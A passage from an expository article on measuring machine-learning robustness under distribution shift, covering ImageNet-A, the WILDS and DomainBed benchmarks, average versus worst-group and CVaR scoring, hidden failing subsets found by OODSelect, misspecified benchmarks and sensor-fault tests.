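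ImageNet-A shows how a robustness test can turn into an accuracy test. Hendrycks and Basart, who also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, built it with colleagues from photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Taori and colleagues found that for networks better than ResNet-50, each further point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

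Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed collections are more vulnerable to this than attacks that search for mistakes. PGD fits that explanation because it uses the model under test to search for a harmful change to each image. But the explanation is incomplete, because the three jailbreak tests also had negative correlations even though their attacks were prepared on other models.

The PGD figure also needs some caution, because Ren and colleagues calculated it on a different set of models from ImageNet-A's. Most of these were versions of four network designs trained against attacks of different strengths. Training against stronger attacks tends to raise accuracy under attack and lower ordinary accuracy, so the negative correlation is partly a result of the choice of models. A set of ordinary networks would probably have shown almost no relationship, because nearly all of them would have failed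 under attack. In either case, ordinary accuracy is a bad guide to robustness under attack.

The chat models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for current ones. Ren and colleagues recommend checking again whenever training methods change.

### Rewarding scale

If a leaderboard ranks models by raw accuracy on shifted data, a laboratory can raise its rank by training a larger model and then describe the result as more robust. On ANLI, for instance, scores had an 86.1% correlation with training compute. Ren and colleagues complain that later researchers moved away from early measures that corrected for general ability. They want new benchmarks to be published with their correlation with capability, and safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. Miller and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of publishing accuracy on both the original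 and shifted data and plotting each new model against the existing line.

Someone who has to deploy a model may reasonably not care about effective robustness. In Taori and colleagues' example, the second model has lower effective robustness than the first, but it makes 100 fewer mistakes per 10,000 shifted images and 1,000 fewer per 10,000 ordinary ones, so a company would gain nothing by choosing the first. Miller and colleagues accept raw shifted accuracy as a legitimate goal and improving ordinary accuracy as a valid way to reach it. They only ask that anyone who proposes a new method for this purpose compare it with the best existing ways of improving ordinary accuracy.

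This reply seems right for choosing among finished models, as long as the shifted test resembles the conditions where the model will be used. A hospital buying software to read tissue slides could not rely on accuracy measured at other hospitals, because models that scored 95% there ranged from useless to excellent at a new one. It would need to test the candidates on its own slides, and could then pick the one with the highest raw accuracy.

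## How do collections of real-world shifts choose between average and worst group?

WILDS, the collection of real-world tests that Koh and colleagues released in 2020, uses both average and worst-group scores. It usually reports an average when a model is tested on hospitals or cameras it has never seen, and the worst group's result when the model has to work for several known groups of people or places. This division is sensible, but the scores still depend heavily on who chose the datasets and defined the groups.

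### Ten datasets and two scoring rules

Every example in WILDS has a domain, a label for the kind of data it belongs to, such as the hospital a tissue slide came from. Koh and colleagues describe the training data and the test data as two mixtures of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Here *P<sub>d</sub>* is the distribution of examples in domain *d*, and *q<sub>d</sub>* is that domain's share of the data. Only the shares change between training and testing.

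When the test domains are all new, researchers call the problem domain generalization. One WILDS dataset has 455,954 small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, which differ in how they stain their slides. A model learns to spot tumours on slides from three hospitals and is scored by its average accuracy on slides from another.

In a subpopulation shift, the training data include every test domain, though some may appear only rarely. The example in WILDS is a set of 448,000 online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless. Ordinary models learn to associate some identities with toxicity, so they may flag a harmless comment because it mentions Black people. For each of eight identities, Koh and colleagues measure accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention it, and they use the lowest of the 16 accuracies as the score.

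The satellite image task combines the two problems. A model trains on pictures from before 2013 and must recognise 62 kinds of building or land use in pictures from 2016 or later. Its score is its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst in. In one example from Koh and colleagues, a model gets 55.3% of images from the Americas right but only 32.8% of those from Africa, so it scores 32.8%. The dataset has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. If nine images in ten came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the average would be about 53%, so the poor result in Africa would barely lower it.

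The table shows how ordinary training did on all ten datasets. Researchers call this training empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because it minimises the average error on the training data.

| Task | Domains | Score | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | Cameras | Average over species (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Spot tumours in tissue | Hospitals | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
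| Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | Laboratory batches | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Find heads of wheat in photographs of fields | Photography sessions | Average over sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Detect toxic comments | Identities mentioned | Worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
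| Recognise land use from satellites | Years and regions | Worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Estimate wealth from satellites | Countries, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewers | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Complete program code | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

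For the comment and review datasets, the score "without the shift" is the average over everyone, so the drop is the gap between that average and the score for the people the model serves badly.

The average suits cases where a developer can't list every group in advance, and the worst group suits cases where they can. A developer can't know every hospital that will buy a program, so they can't find the worst one, but they can estimate the average from a sample of new hospitals. They can list identities or world regions in advance and check each of them.

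However, the tumour test uses only one new hospital, so its average is over patches of tissue and is a poor guide to accuracy at the next hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a network trained in the standard way on this dataset correctly classified 96.6% of new patches from the training hospitals, 78.7% at one unfamiliar hospital and 67.3% at another.

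Worst-group scores are unreliable when there are many small groups. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out this problem with accuracy at the worst camera location when some locations have only a handful of images. If a model is 80% accurate at each of 50 locations and is tested on 20 images from each, the worst location will typically show an accuracy of about 60% by chance. WILDS's 10th-percentile rule for reviewers is a reasonable compromise, because it depends less on a single unlucky group. Jiang and colleagues instead emphasise overall accuracy and the average over groups, which are steadier but do not measure the worst case.

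### Choosing shifts that do damage

Koh and colleagues set three conditions for including a dataset. It had to resemble a real use, which they judged with experts in each field. The shift had to make ordinary models do much worse. The problem also had to look solvable, so they wanted training data from several domains so that a model might learn what changes across domains and what stays the same.

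It is hard to tell whether a shift has caused a drop in performance. In the wheat dataset, for example, models train on European fields and are tested on North American ones. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the crop grows densely, so a model might do worse in a new region even if it had trained there. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore compared two models on the test domains, one trained without any data from those domains and one trained with some. For wheat, the model trained with some scored 63.3 and the other scored 49.6, so the shift itself lowered the score by about 14 points.

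Koh and colleagues rejected several datasets after checks like this. One came from the New York police's "stop-and-frisk" policy. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between places, but training specifically on the worst-served groups did not help. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had the worst results even though they made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues concluded that the data for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

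Models that had to recognise which kinds of object were present in driving scenes showed no substantial drop in performance in new weather, at new times or in new places. Earlier studies had found drops on the same dataset for harder tasks, such as locating each object. Changes of product category or date in Amazon reviews often had only modest effects. On a genetics dataset, no model did well on every cell type, even after training on data from all of them.

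This is a defensible way to choose tests for new methods. A dataset can't show that a new method is better if ordinary training already succeeds on it or if every method is bound to fail on it.

But Koh and colleagues say they kept only datasets with a large drop, so the ten drops in the table are not evidence that harmful shifts are common. The datasets they left out suggest that at least some realistic shifts do little harm. To estimate how common harmful shifts are, someone would have to choose a representative set of applications before measuring anything, then publish every result.

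Requiring problems to be solvable biases the collection in the other direction, by excluding some of the worst shifts. Koh and colleagues give the example of a hospital abruptly changing how it performs a procedure. Such a change is a serious danger to patients but makes a poor benchmark, because earlier data may contain nothing that would prepare a model for it. The stop-and-frisk data show another gap in coverage. A model that is wrong more often about Black pedestrians treats them unfairly whether or not a distribution shift is the cause.

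### Ordinary training against the specialists

Koh and colleagues also tried three methods designed for shifted data. CORAL penalises a network if the features it computes have different averages and covariances in different domains. IRM trains a network to compute features for which the same simple classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO gives more weight in training to whichever domain has the highest error.

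Ordinary training had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. Group DRO, which is designed to improve performance on the worst group, raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. On satellite images, it scored 30.8% in the worst region, slightly below ordinary training's 32.3%.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already reported a similar result on older datasets. Researchers had published dozens of domain generalization methods but had tested them with different datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine training methods, including ERM. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They then repeated the study twice with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks.

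A developer who tries 20 combinations must choose which of the resulting models to keep. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose. The first keeps the model that does best on fresh images from the training domains. The second holds out each training domain in turn and keeps the settings that work best on the domain left out. The third uses the hidden test domain, which would be cheating in a real comparison but suggests what better selection might achieve. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets for six of the methods.

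| Training method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on held-out training domains | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, but the choice of rule moved ERM's own average by five points. Much of that movement came from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue. On this dataset, the way settings are selected can create an apparent breakthrough for IRM. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when the researchers chose settings on the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% when they chose them on the test domain. Comparing IRM's 70.2% with ERM's 52.0%, across the two rules, would give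 a gain of 18 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. They also asked researchers to limit and disclose any use of the test domain. Before DomainBed, many papers had not explained how they chose their settings.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, were more careful. Their ERM beat every published result partly because they used a larger network and stronger data augmentation, and they acknowledged that some rival methods might improve with the same changes. Their comparison under equal conditions is stronger evidence than the comparison with published results, and it is a good example of a benchmark correcting a field's mistaken view of its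 progress.

DomainBed's headline figures are averages, however, and ranking methods by their worst domain sometimes produces a different winner. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, ERM averaged 85.7% against 84.5% for the best earlier result, but its lowest score on any domain was 78.0%, against 78.6% for the earlier method. That difference could easily be chance, but the reversal is larger on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. There ERM averaged 77.4% against 75.9%, but its lowest score was 63.3% against 67.6%. On the other two datasets for which the paper makes this comparison, ERM scored higher on both measures.

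Researchers still use DomainBed and average the results across its domains, as *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) does. However, the hidden domain may no longer be unfamiliar. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that models such as CLIP have often already been trained on similar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the datasets, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally just collect and label some.

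### Can one selection rule serve both aims?

DomainBed did not settle how to choose a model. Koh and colleagues chose theirs by performance on domains outside both the training and test sets, and found that this worked at least as well as using the training domains. They suggest that DomainBed's result may differ because it has few domains, some of them very different from one another.

In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) also favour unfamiliar domains. They used linear classifiers, whose complexity they could control precisely. A complex classifier can fit peculiarities of the training domains, and fresh images from the same domains don't expose this problem because they share those peculiarities.

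The same paper connects average and worst-case error. Let *L<sub>p</sub>* be a model's error on a randomly drawn domain *p*, and let *L̄* and Var(*L*) be the mean and variance of its error across all domains. Then, with probability at least 1 − *κ*,

$$L_p \le \bar L + \sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

Suppose a model's average error is 10%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between domains. The formula guarantees an error below about 32% on at least 19 of 20 domains and below about 60% on at least 99 of 100. It gives no useful limit for the worst domain.

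Li and colleagues then argue that a selection rule that works for the average should also work for the worst case. Their proof replaces the unknown variance with an upper limit that depends only on the average. It therefore doesn't distinguish a model with similar errors everywhere from one with the same average and a single disastrous domain, which is the difference a worst-case score is meant to measure.

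Experience with WILDS suggests the opposite. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues found that, on the camera-trap and satellite datasets, it was crucial to tune separately for each performance measure. Small changes to the training settings also improved the ordinary baseline considerably, mainly on satellite images. So WILDS, too, had started with an undertuned baseline, which would have made later methods look better than they were.

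### Larger networks and a quiet leaderboard

Specialised methods did well on the public WILDS leaderboards in the benchmark's first months. A 2021 post by Stanford AI Lab reports that Fish, a method that favours training steps useful in several domains at once, was leading on several datasets. Larger networks later took the lead on camera-trap photographs. Goyal (2023) compared FLYP, a new way of adapting CLIP, with the four leading entries. The figures are macro F1 scores, which give rare species as much weight as common ones.

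| Method | Network | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSGD | ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| ERM | PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| ERM | ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model Soups | ViT-L | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| FLYP | ViT-L, larger images | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

Two of the four leaderboard entries used ordinary training. From the first row to the last, the score on new cameras rose by 13 points, but the gap between familiar and new cameras shrank by only 0.6. As with accuracy on the line, most of the gain came from better recognition overall. Koh and colleagues had prepared for this by asking for both figures and planning a separate leaderboard for entries with other networks or extra data.

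WILDS has changed little since December 2021, when version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of its datasets. In announcing that version, the WILDS team reported that many methods did no better than ordinary training even with the extra data. The home page still presented version 2.0 as its update in July 2026, and an Ecosyste.ms record from April 2025 dates the last code change to January 2024. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* used a copy of the tumour data from elsewhere after failing to reach the official download server.

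Researchers still use the datasets and scoring rules, though the competition for first place has ended. *Proposal2Adapter* (November 2026), a paper on adapting models with a few images from a new domain, uses the official test sets and measures. On satellite images, its method reaches 58.95% accuracy overall and 46.48% in the worst region. A competing method, DA-MergeLoRA, does better in the worst region but worse overall, so which method ranks higher depends on the measure.

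### Worst-group tests that disagree

Scoring methods by their worst group doesn't settle which one is best either. Some benchmarks test for spurious correlations, such as the watery backgrounds in Waterbirds. These are misleading clues that hold for most of the training data but fail for some groups. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods to check whether the methods that did well on one of these benchmarks did well on others.

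Methods that did well on one benchmark often did not do well on another. Results on Waterbirds and on NICO++, which shows objects in varied contexts, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on both benchmarks, so the disagreement did not arise because all the methods had reached the maximum score on one of them.

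Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement within WILDS, but on much less evidence. They use the original WILDS results, which cover only four training methods, and several of those scores are averages.

They propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** Different methods must get different worst-group scores.
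- **Convergent validity:** The benchmark must agree with others that pose a similar problem, and disagree with those that don't.

To judge which benchmarks pose a similar problem, they measure how much the misleading clue contributes to the difficulty. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, which makes it costly to rely on the clue. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels *Y* of the worst group's test inputs *X*:

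$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{ordinary model})}$$

A high *K* means that discouraging use of the clue helps a lot. *K* is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for the celebrity faces dataset, but −0.47 for NICO++, so misleading clues are probably not the main difficulty in NICO++. This helps explain why its results differ from those on Waterbirds, since the two test different abilities even though both report worst-group accuracy.

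ImageNetBG, an image-background test, failed all three conditions. Its groups had nearly equal accuracy under ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, so singling out a worst group meant little. MultiNLI, a language test built for another purpose, met the first two conditions but not the third.

When benchmarks conflict, researchers usually average the results. Bell and colleagues instead recommend that a developer calculate *K* for the new problem and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This makes sense in principle, but so far the benefit is small. Across eight test datasets, the method chosen this way beat the one with the best overall average six times, by at most 2.2 points, and lost by 3.6 points on one of the other two. The mean gain was about a third of a point.

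### The groups somebody named

Both *K* and worst-group accuracy depend on which groups someone chose to list, and the accuracy for each listed group is itself an average. The satellite model's 32.8% accuracy for Africa, for instance, would be the same if the model were right on 50% of the images in one half of the African test set and 15.6% in the other.

Groups that are not listed have no effect on the worst-group score. The comments dataset lists eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A model could flag every harmless comment about disabled people without lowering its score, unless the comments also mentioned one of the eight. Even a listed category may be left out. Jiang and colleagues note that WILDS's evaluation program excludes a region labelled "Other" from the worst-region score for satellite images.

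Finer groups help until they become too small to measure, as with the camera locations. Other researchers have tried searching for failing groups instead of naming them in advance, but most worst-group benchmarks still use a fixed list.

Listing the right groups is not always enough to reveal a gap between them. In the satellite data, Koh and colleagues found that the gap between regions appeared only when they tested on images from later years. A developer who compared Africa with the Americas using images from the training period would have found no gap.

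## What can an average over shifted data conceal?

An average over shifted data can hide a condition in which a model fails almost completely. It can also hide large groups of examples on which the models with the best ordinary accuracy do worse than other models.

### How bad the worst condition can be

Let *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>k</sub>* be a model's error rates in *k* conditions that count equally, and let *ē* be their mean. Since no error rate can be negative, the worst one is at most *k* times the mean:

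$$\max_c e_c \le k\,\bar e$$

For a given mean, the worst error is highest when the model is perfect in every other condition. For example, a mean error of 5% over 15 corruptions allows an error of 75% on one of them. A model with a mean error above one fifteenth, or about 6.7%, could get every foggy image wrong. A model with ResNet-50's mean error on ImageNet-C, about 61%, could get every image wrong on nine of the 15 corruptions.

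When groups differ in size, a group's error rate is at most the mean error over all the data divided by the group's share of the data. A program that is wrong about 2% of all patients could therefore be wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 2% of them. An average over several attacks can hide a high error rate in the same way, and it is harder to justify because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

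The standard deviation *s* of the error rates gives a tighter limit:

$$\max_c e_c \le \bar e + s\sqrt{k-1}$$

A leaderboard could print the standard deviation across corruptions beside the mean error without any further testing. If the mean over 15 corruptions is 5% and the standard deviation is two percentage points, no corruption can have an error above about 12.5%. If the error is 75% on one corruption and zero on the rest, the mean is still 5%, but the standard deviation is nearly 19 points, and anyone who saw it would know that the errors were very uneven.

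### Between the mean and the minimum

The most direct alternative to the mean is the minimum accuracy, or equivalently the highest error. A low quantile is a less extreme choice, giving the accuracy that all but a chosen share of conditions meet or exceed. WILDS, for example, uses the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction of conditions. The name comes from finance, where analysts use it to describe losses on the worst days. If *e*<sub>(1)</sub> is the highest error rate, *e*<sub>(2)</sub> the next highest and so on, and *αk* is a whole number, then

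$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha k}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha k} e_{(i)}$$

Setting *α* to 1 gives the mean, and setting it to 1/*k* gives the worst condition. The table compares these measures for three imaginary models in 20 hospitals. It uses *α* = 0.1, so CVaR covers the worst two hospitals.

| Model | Error rates | Mean | Second-worst hospital | CVaR | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
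| A | 4% in 18 hospitals, 10% in two | 4.6% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 4% in 18 hospitals, 10% in one, 90% in one | 8.6% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| C | 9% in every hospital | 9.0% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Model B has a better mean than C despite being useless in one hospital. The result at the second-worst hospital, a quantile, doesn't distinguish A from B because it doesn't depend on how bad the results are beyond the cut-off. CVaR distinguishes them because it includes those results.

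CVaR is also the highest overall error that a change in the mix of conditions could cause if no condition's share grew to more than 1/*α* times its present size. In the example, each hospital has 5% of the patients and could grow to at most 50%. If B's two worst hospitals each grew that much, B's overall error would be 50%. Choosing *α* therefore means deciding how much the mix might change.

### Groups on which better models do worse

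All these measures require a list of conditions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden failures without such a list. They suspected that accuracy on the line, the tendency of accuracy on shifted data to rise with ordinary accuracy, holds for many datasets as a whole but not for large subsets of them.

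Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. The researchers measure each model's ordinary accuracy and record which shifted examples it gets right. An algorithm then searches for a subset of the shifted examples, of a size *S* fixed in advance, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the algorithm gives each example *j* a weight *s<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

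$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathbf{a},\, \mathbf{b}(\mathbf{s})\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here **a** contains the models' ordinary accuracies and **b**(**s**) contains their accuracies on the weighted examples, both after the probit transform. The first term is the correlation between the two. The second is a penalty, with strength *λ*, that keeps the total weight close to *S*.

A search like this could easily find chance correlations, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using one set of models and measured the correlation on another. The negative correlations were weaker but still appeared when the two sets of models came from different network families.

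They also had to show that they had not simply collected the hardest examples. The examples that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, while random subsets had strongly positive correlations, like the full datasets. Choosing the images least like the training data, as measured with CLIP, did not produce the negative correlations either.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3, their threshold for a reversed relationship. The shares are rounded as in the paper.

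| Task | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell chest X-rays with a finding from those without | 71,433 | 55,000 | 75% |
| Detect toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 50% |
| Spot tumours, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 40% |
| Recognise objects in a new photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Spot tumours, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 25% |
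| Identify animals at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Recognise objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The team trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. X-rays without a finding made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the collection, so a different balance of labels can't explain the reversal. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart).

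One possible cause is a misleading cue. In an example from MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a model learns to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays, then misses the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, says in the article that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

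The model with the best ordinary accuracy could be the worst on the subset, but the table doesn't establish this. A correlation of −0.3 means only that models with better ordinary accuracy tend to do somewhat worse on the subset. It doesn't measure how much worse they do.

The large shares also need careful reading, because a subset can contain many examples that have little to do with the reversal. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 pictures right and model B gets 60. Both are right on 40 and both wrong on 10, while A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 20. If we remove 11 of the pictures that only A got right, B leads by 60 to 59 on the remaining 89. Calling A the worse model for 89% of the pictures would be misleading, since the two do equally well on 50 of those 89. Salaudeen and colleagues need a pattern that holds across many models, which is much harder to find by chance, but their subsets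 can also contain many examples that contribute little to the pattern.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation. When a task has two answers, a model that gives the true answer for a mislabelled image loses a point, so better models do worse on mislabelled images. The comparison with the most misclassified examples shows that the subsets are not just the hardest images, but it doesn't rule out subsets that combine a moderate number of wrong labels with many neutral examples. The three largest shares in the table all come from tasks with two answers, and software extracted the labels of the fifth X-ray collection from radiologists' reports. Asking radiologists to recheck a sample of the selected images would help determine whether wrong labels explain the result.

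The subsets seem to have some content in common. At the new camera location, they included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures but left out daylight pictures of bobcats in the middle of the frame. But when the team used AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, the descriptions were inconsistent, so a hospital could not easily turn such a subset into a rule about which patients to watch.

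CLIP-style models, tested without any training on these tasks, had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues don't treat this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have trained on both the ordinary and the shifted images, or on neither.

The study's main finding holds despite these doubts. A dataset can show a strong positive correlation overall and a negative one over a large part of it, so accuracy on the line is weak evidence that misleading cues do no harm. Salaudeen and colleagues write more cautiously in the published abstract that the pattern "can be an artifact" of pooling different kinds of examples.

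### Shifts that leave the misleading cue intact

A benchmark may also fail to reveal that a model relies on misleading cues because its shifted data contain no examples where those cues do harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading datasets have this problem.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses the example of cows, which people mostly photograph on grass, and camels, which they mostly photograph on sand. A model that identifies the animal by the background does well on these pictures. It also does well on test pictures from another country if they still show cows on grass. Such a benchmark is misspecified, meaning that a model can use every correlation in its training data, including the misleading ones, and still succeed on the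 shifted data.

The shift has to break the link between background and animal to reveal the model's reliance on the background. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, states that in the new data the misleading correlation must reverse or become weak enough compared with the noise.

A small calculation shows how weak. Suppose a program measures an animal's shape and its background. Each measurement equals 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the new data the background's link to the animal is multiplied by *β*, while shape works as before. A classifier that adds the two measurements and one that uses only shape have accuracies of

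$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{both}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+\beta}{\sqrt 2}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shape}} = \Phi(1) \approx 84.1\%$$

where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve.

| Background's link to the animal in the new data | *β* | Shape and background | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Gone | 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
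| Reversed | −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Using the background improves accuracy until *β* falls below about 0.41. The classifier that relies on this cue would therefore still rank first on a benchmark that halved the cue's strength, despite losing more than six points of accuracy. So a large drop in accuracy, which Koh and colleagues required for every WILDS dataset, doesn't guarantee that a benchmark penalises reliance on misleading cues.

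Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on such cues, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A dataset whose models lie on a rising line therefore can't meet them. Most of the datasets they checked from DomainBed and WILDS still showed accuracy on the line. A dataset without the line may still be a poor test, however, because noisy labels can also break the relationship.

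The cue does reverse in Colored MNIST, a dataset of misleadingly coloured digits. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three domains, in which colour correlates with the label in the same direction in two domains and in the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods had high accuracy in the first two and poor accuracy in the third. When another domain was added, the gap between the worst and the median domain was large if the new domain's correlation matched the first two, but nearly closed if it was reversed. Someone who averaged over domains could therefore improve a method's score just by including more easy domains.

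Calling a dataset "misspecified" is harsh when it may serve other purposes. If a hospital wants to know how accurate a program will be on ordinary patients elsewhere, a test that preserves the usual correlations may be realistic. The result is misleading only when researchers cite it as evidence that a model ignores those correlations.

The two studies, which share a lead author, explain the same pattern differently. One argues that harmful shifts are missing from most datasets, while the other finds them hidden inside the same datasets. Both explanations could be true of different parts of a dataset. Separate scores will reveal harmful examples that are already there, but if the examples are missing, new data must be collected. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that can break old correlations.

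### Benchmarks that report both figures

Two benchmarks from 2026 include a worst-case figure alongside the usual ones. Both deal with faulty sensors, and the conditions to test are easy to list because engineers have catalogued how sensors fail.

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested models that estimate a quantity from other measurements, such as heart rate from a wristband or tyre temperature from a car's controls and movements. Their benchmark, MuViS-C, covers nine datasets and ten kinds of fault, including drift, noise and a sensor stuck at one value. It applies each fault to one sensor at a time, at 20 severities, and averages the model's error over all combinations.

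For the worst case, they compare each model with a trivial one that always predicts the average of the training data. The crossing severity is the lowest severity at which some fault in some sensor makes the model no better than this:

$$s_{\text{cross}} = \min_{d,\,c}\; \min\big\{\, s : \mathrm{RMSE}_{d,c,s} \ge \mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{naive}} \,\big\}$$

RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is a standard measure of how far estimates are from the truth. The symbol *d* stands for the fault, *c* for the sensor and *s* for the severity on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher crossing severity is better. The table gives each model's mean rank over the nine datasets, where 1 is best.

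| Model | Type | Rank by average error | Rank by crossing severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| CatBoost | Decision trees | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | Recurrent network | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| TST-F2F | Transformer pretrained on simulated faults | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| ModernTCN | Convolutional network | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| TST-PGD | Transformer trained on worst-case changes | 5.6 | 4.4 |
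| TST | Ordinary transformer | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| PatchTSMixer | Simple network that mixes time steps and sensors | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| TST-ISensD | Transformer trained with missing sensors | 7.7 | 4.4 |

XGBoost ranks first on average error but sixth on crossing severity, while TST-ISensD ranks last on average error but ties for third on crossing severity. The rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.3.

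On the heart-rate data, ModernTCN had by far the lowest average error under faults, at 5.3 beats per minute, compared with 9.7 for xLSTM-Mixer. But one fault made ModernTCN no better than the trivial model at a severity of 0.45, and no fault did that to xLSTM-Mixer at any severity tested. A user might prefer ModernTCN to get good readings most of the time, or xLSTM-Mixer to avoid useless ones.

The worst-case ranking is much less certain, though. A standard test found clear differences between the models in average error (*p* < 0.001) but not in crossing severity (*p* = 0.187), so the order in the last column could largely be chance. TST-F2F, for example, never crossed the threshold on four datasets but crossed it at the lowest severity tested on two others. Crossing severity also doesn't measure how large the error becomes after a model crosses the threshold.

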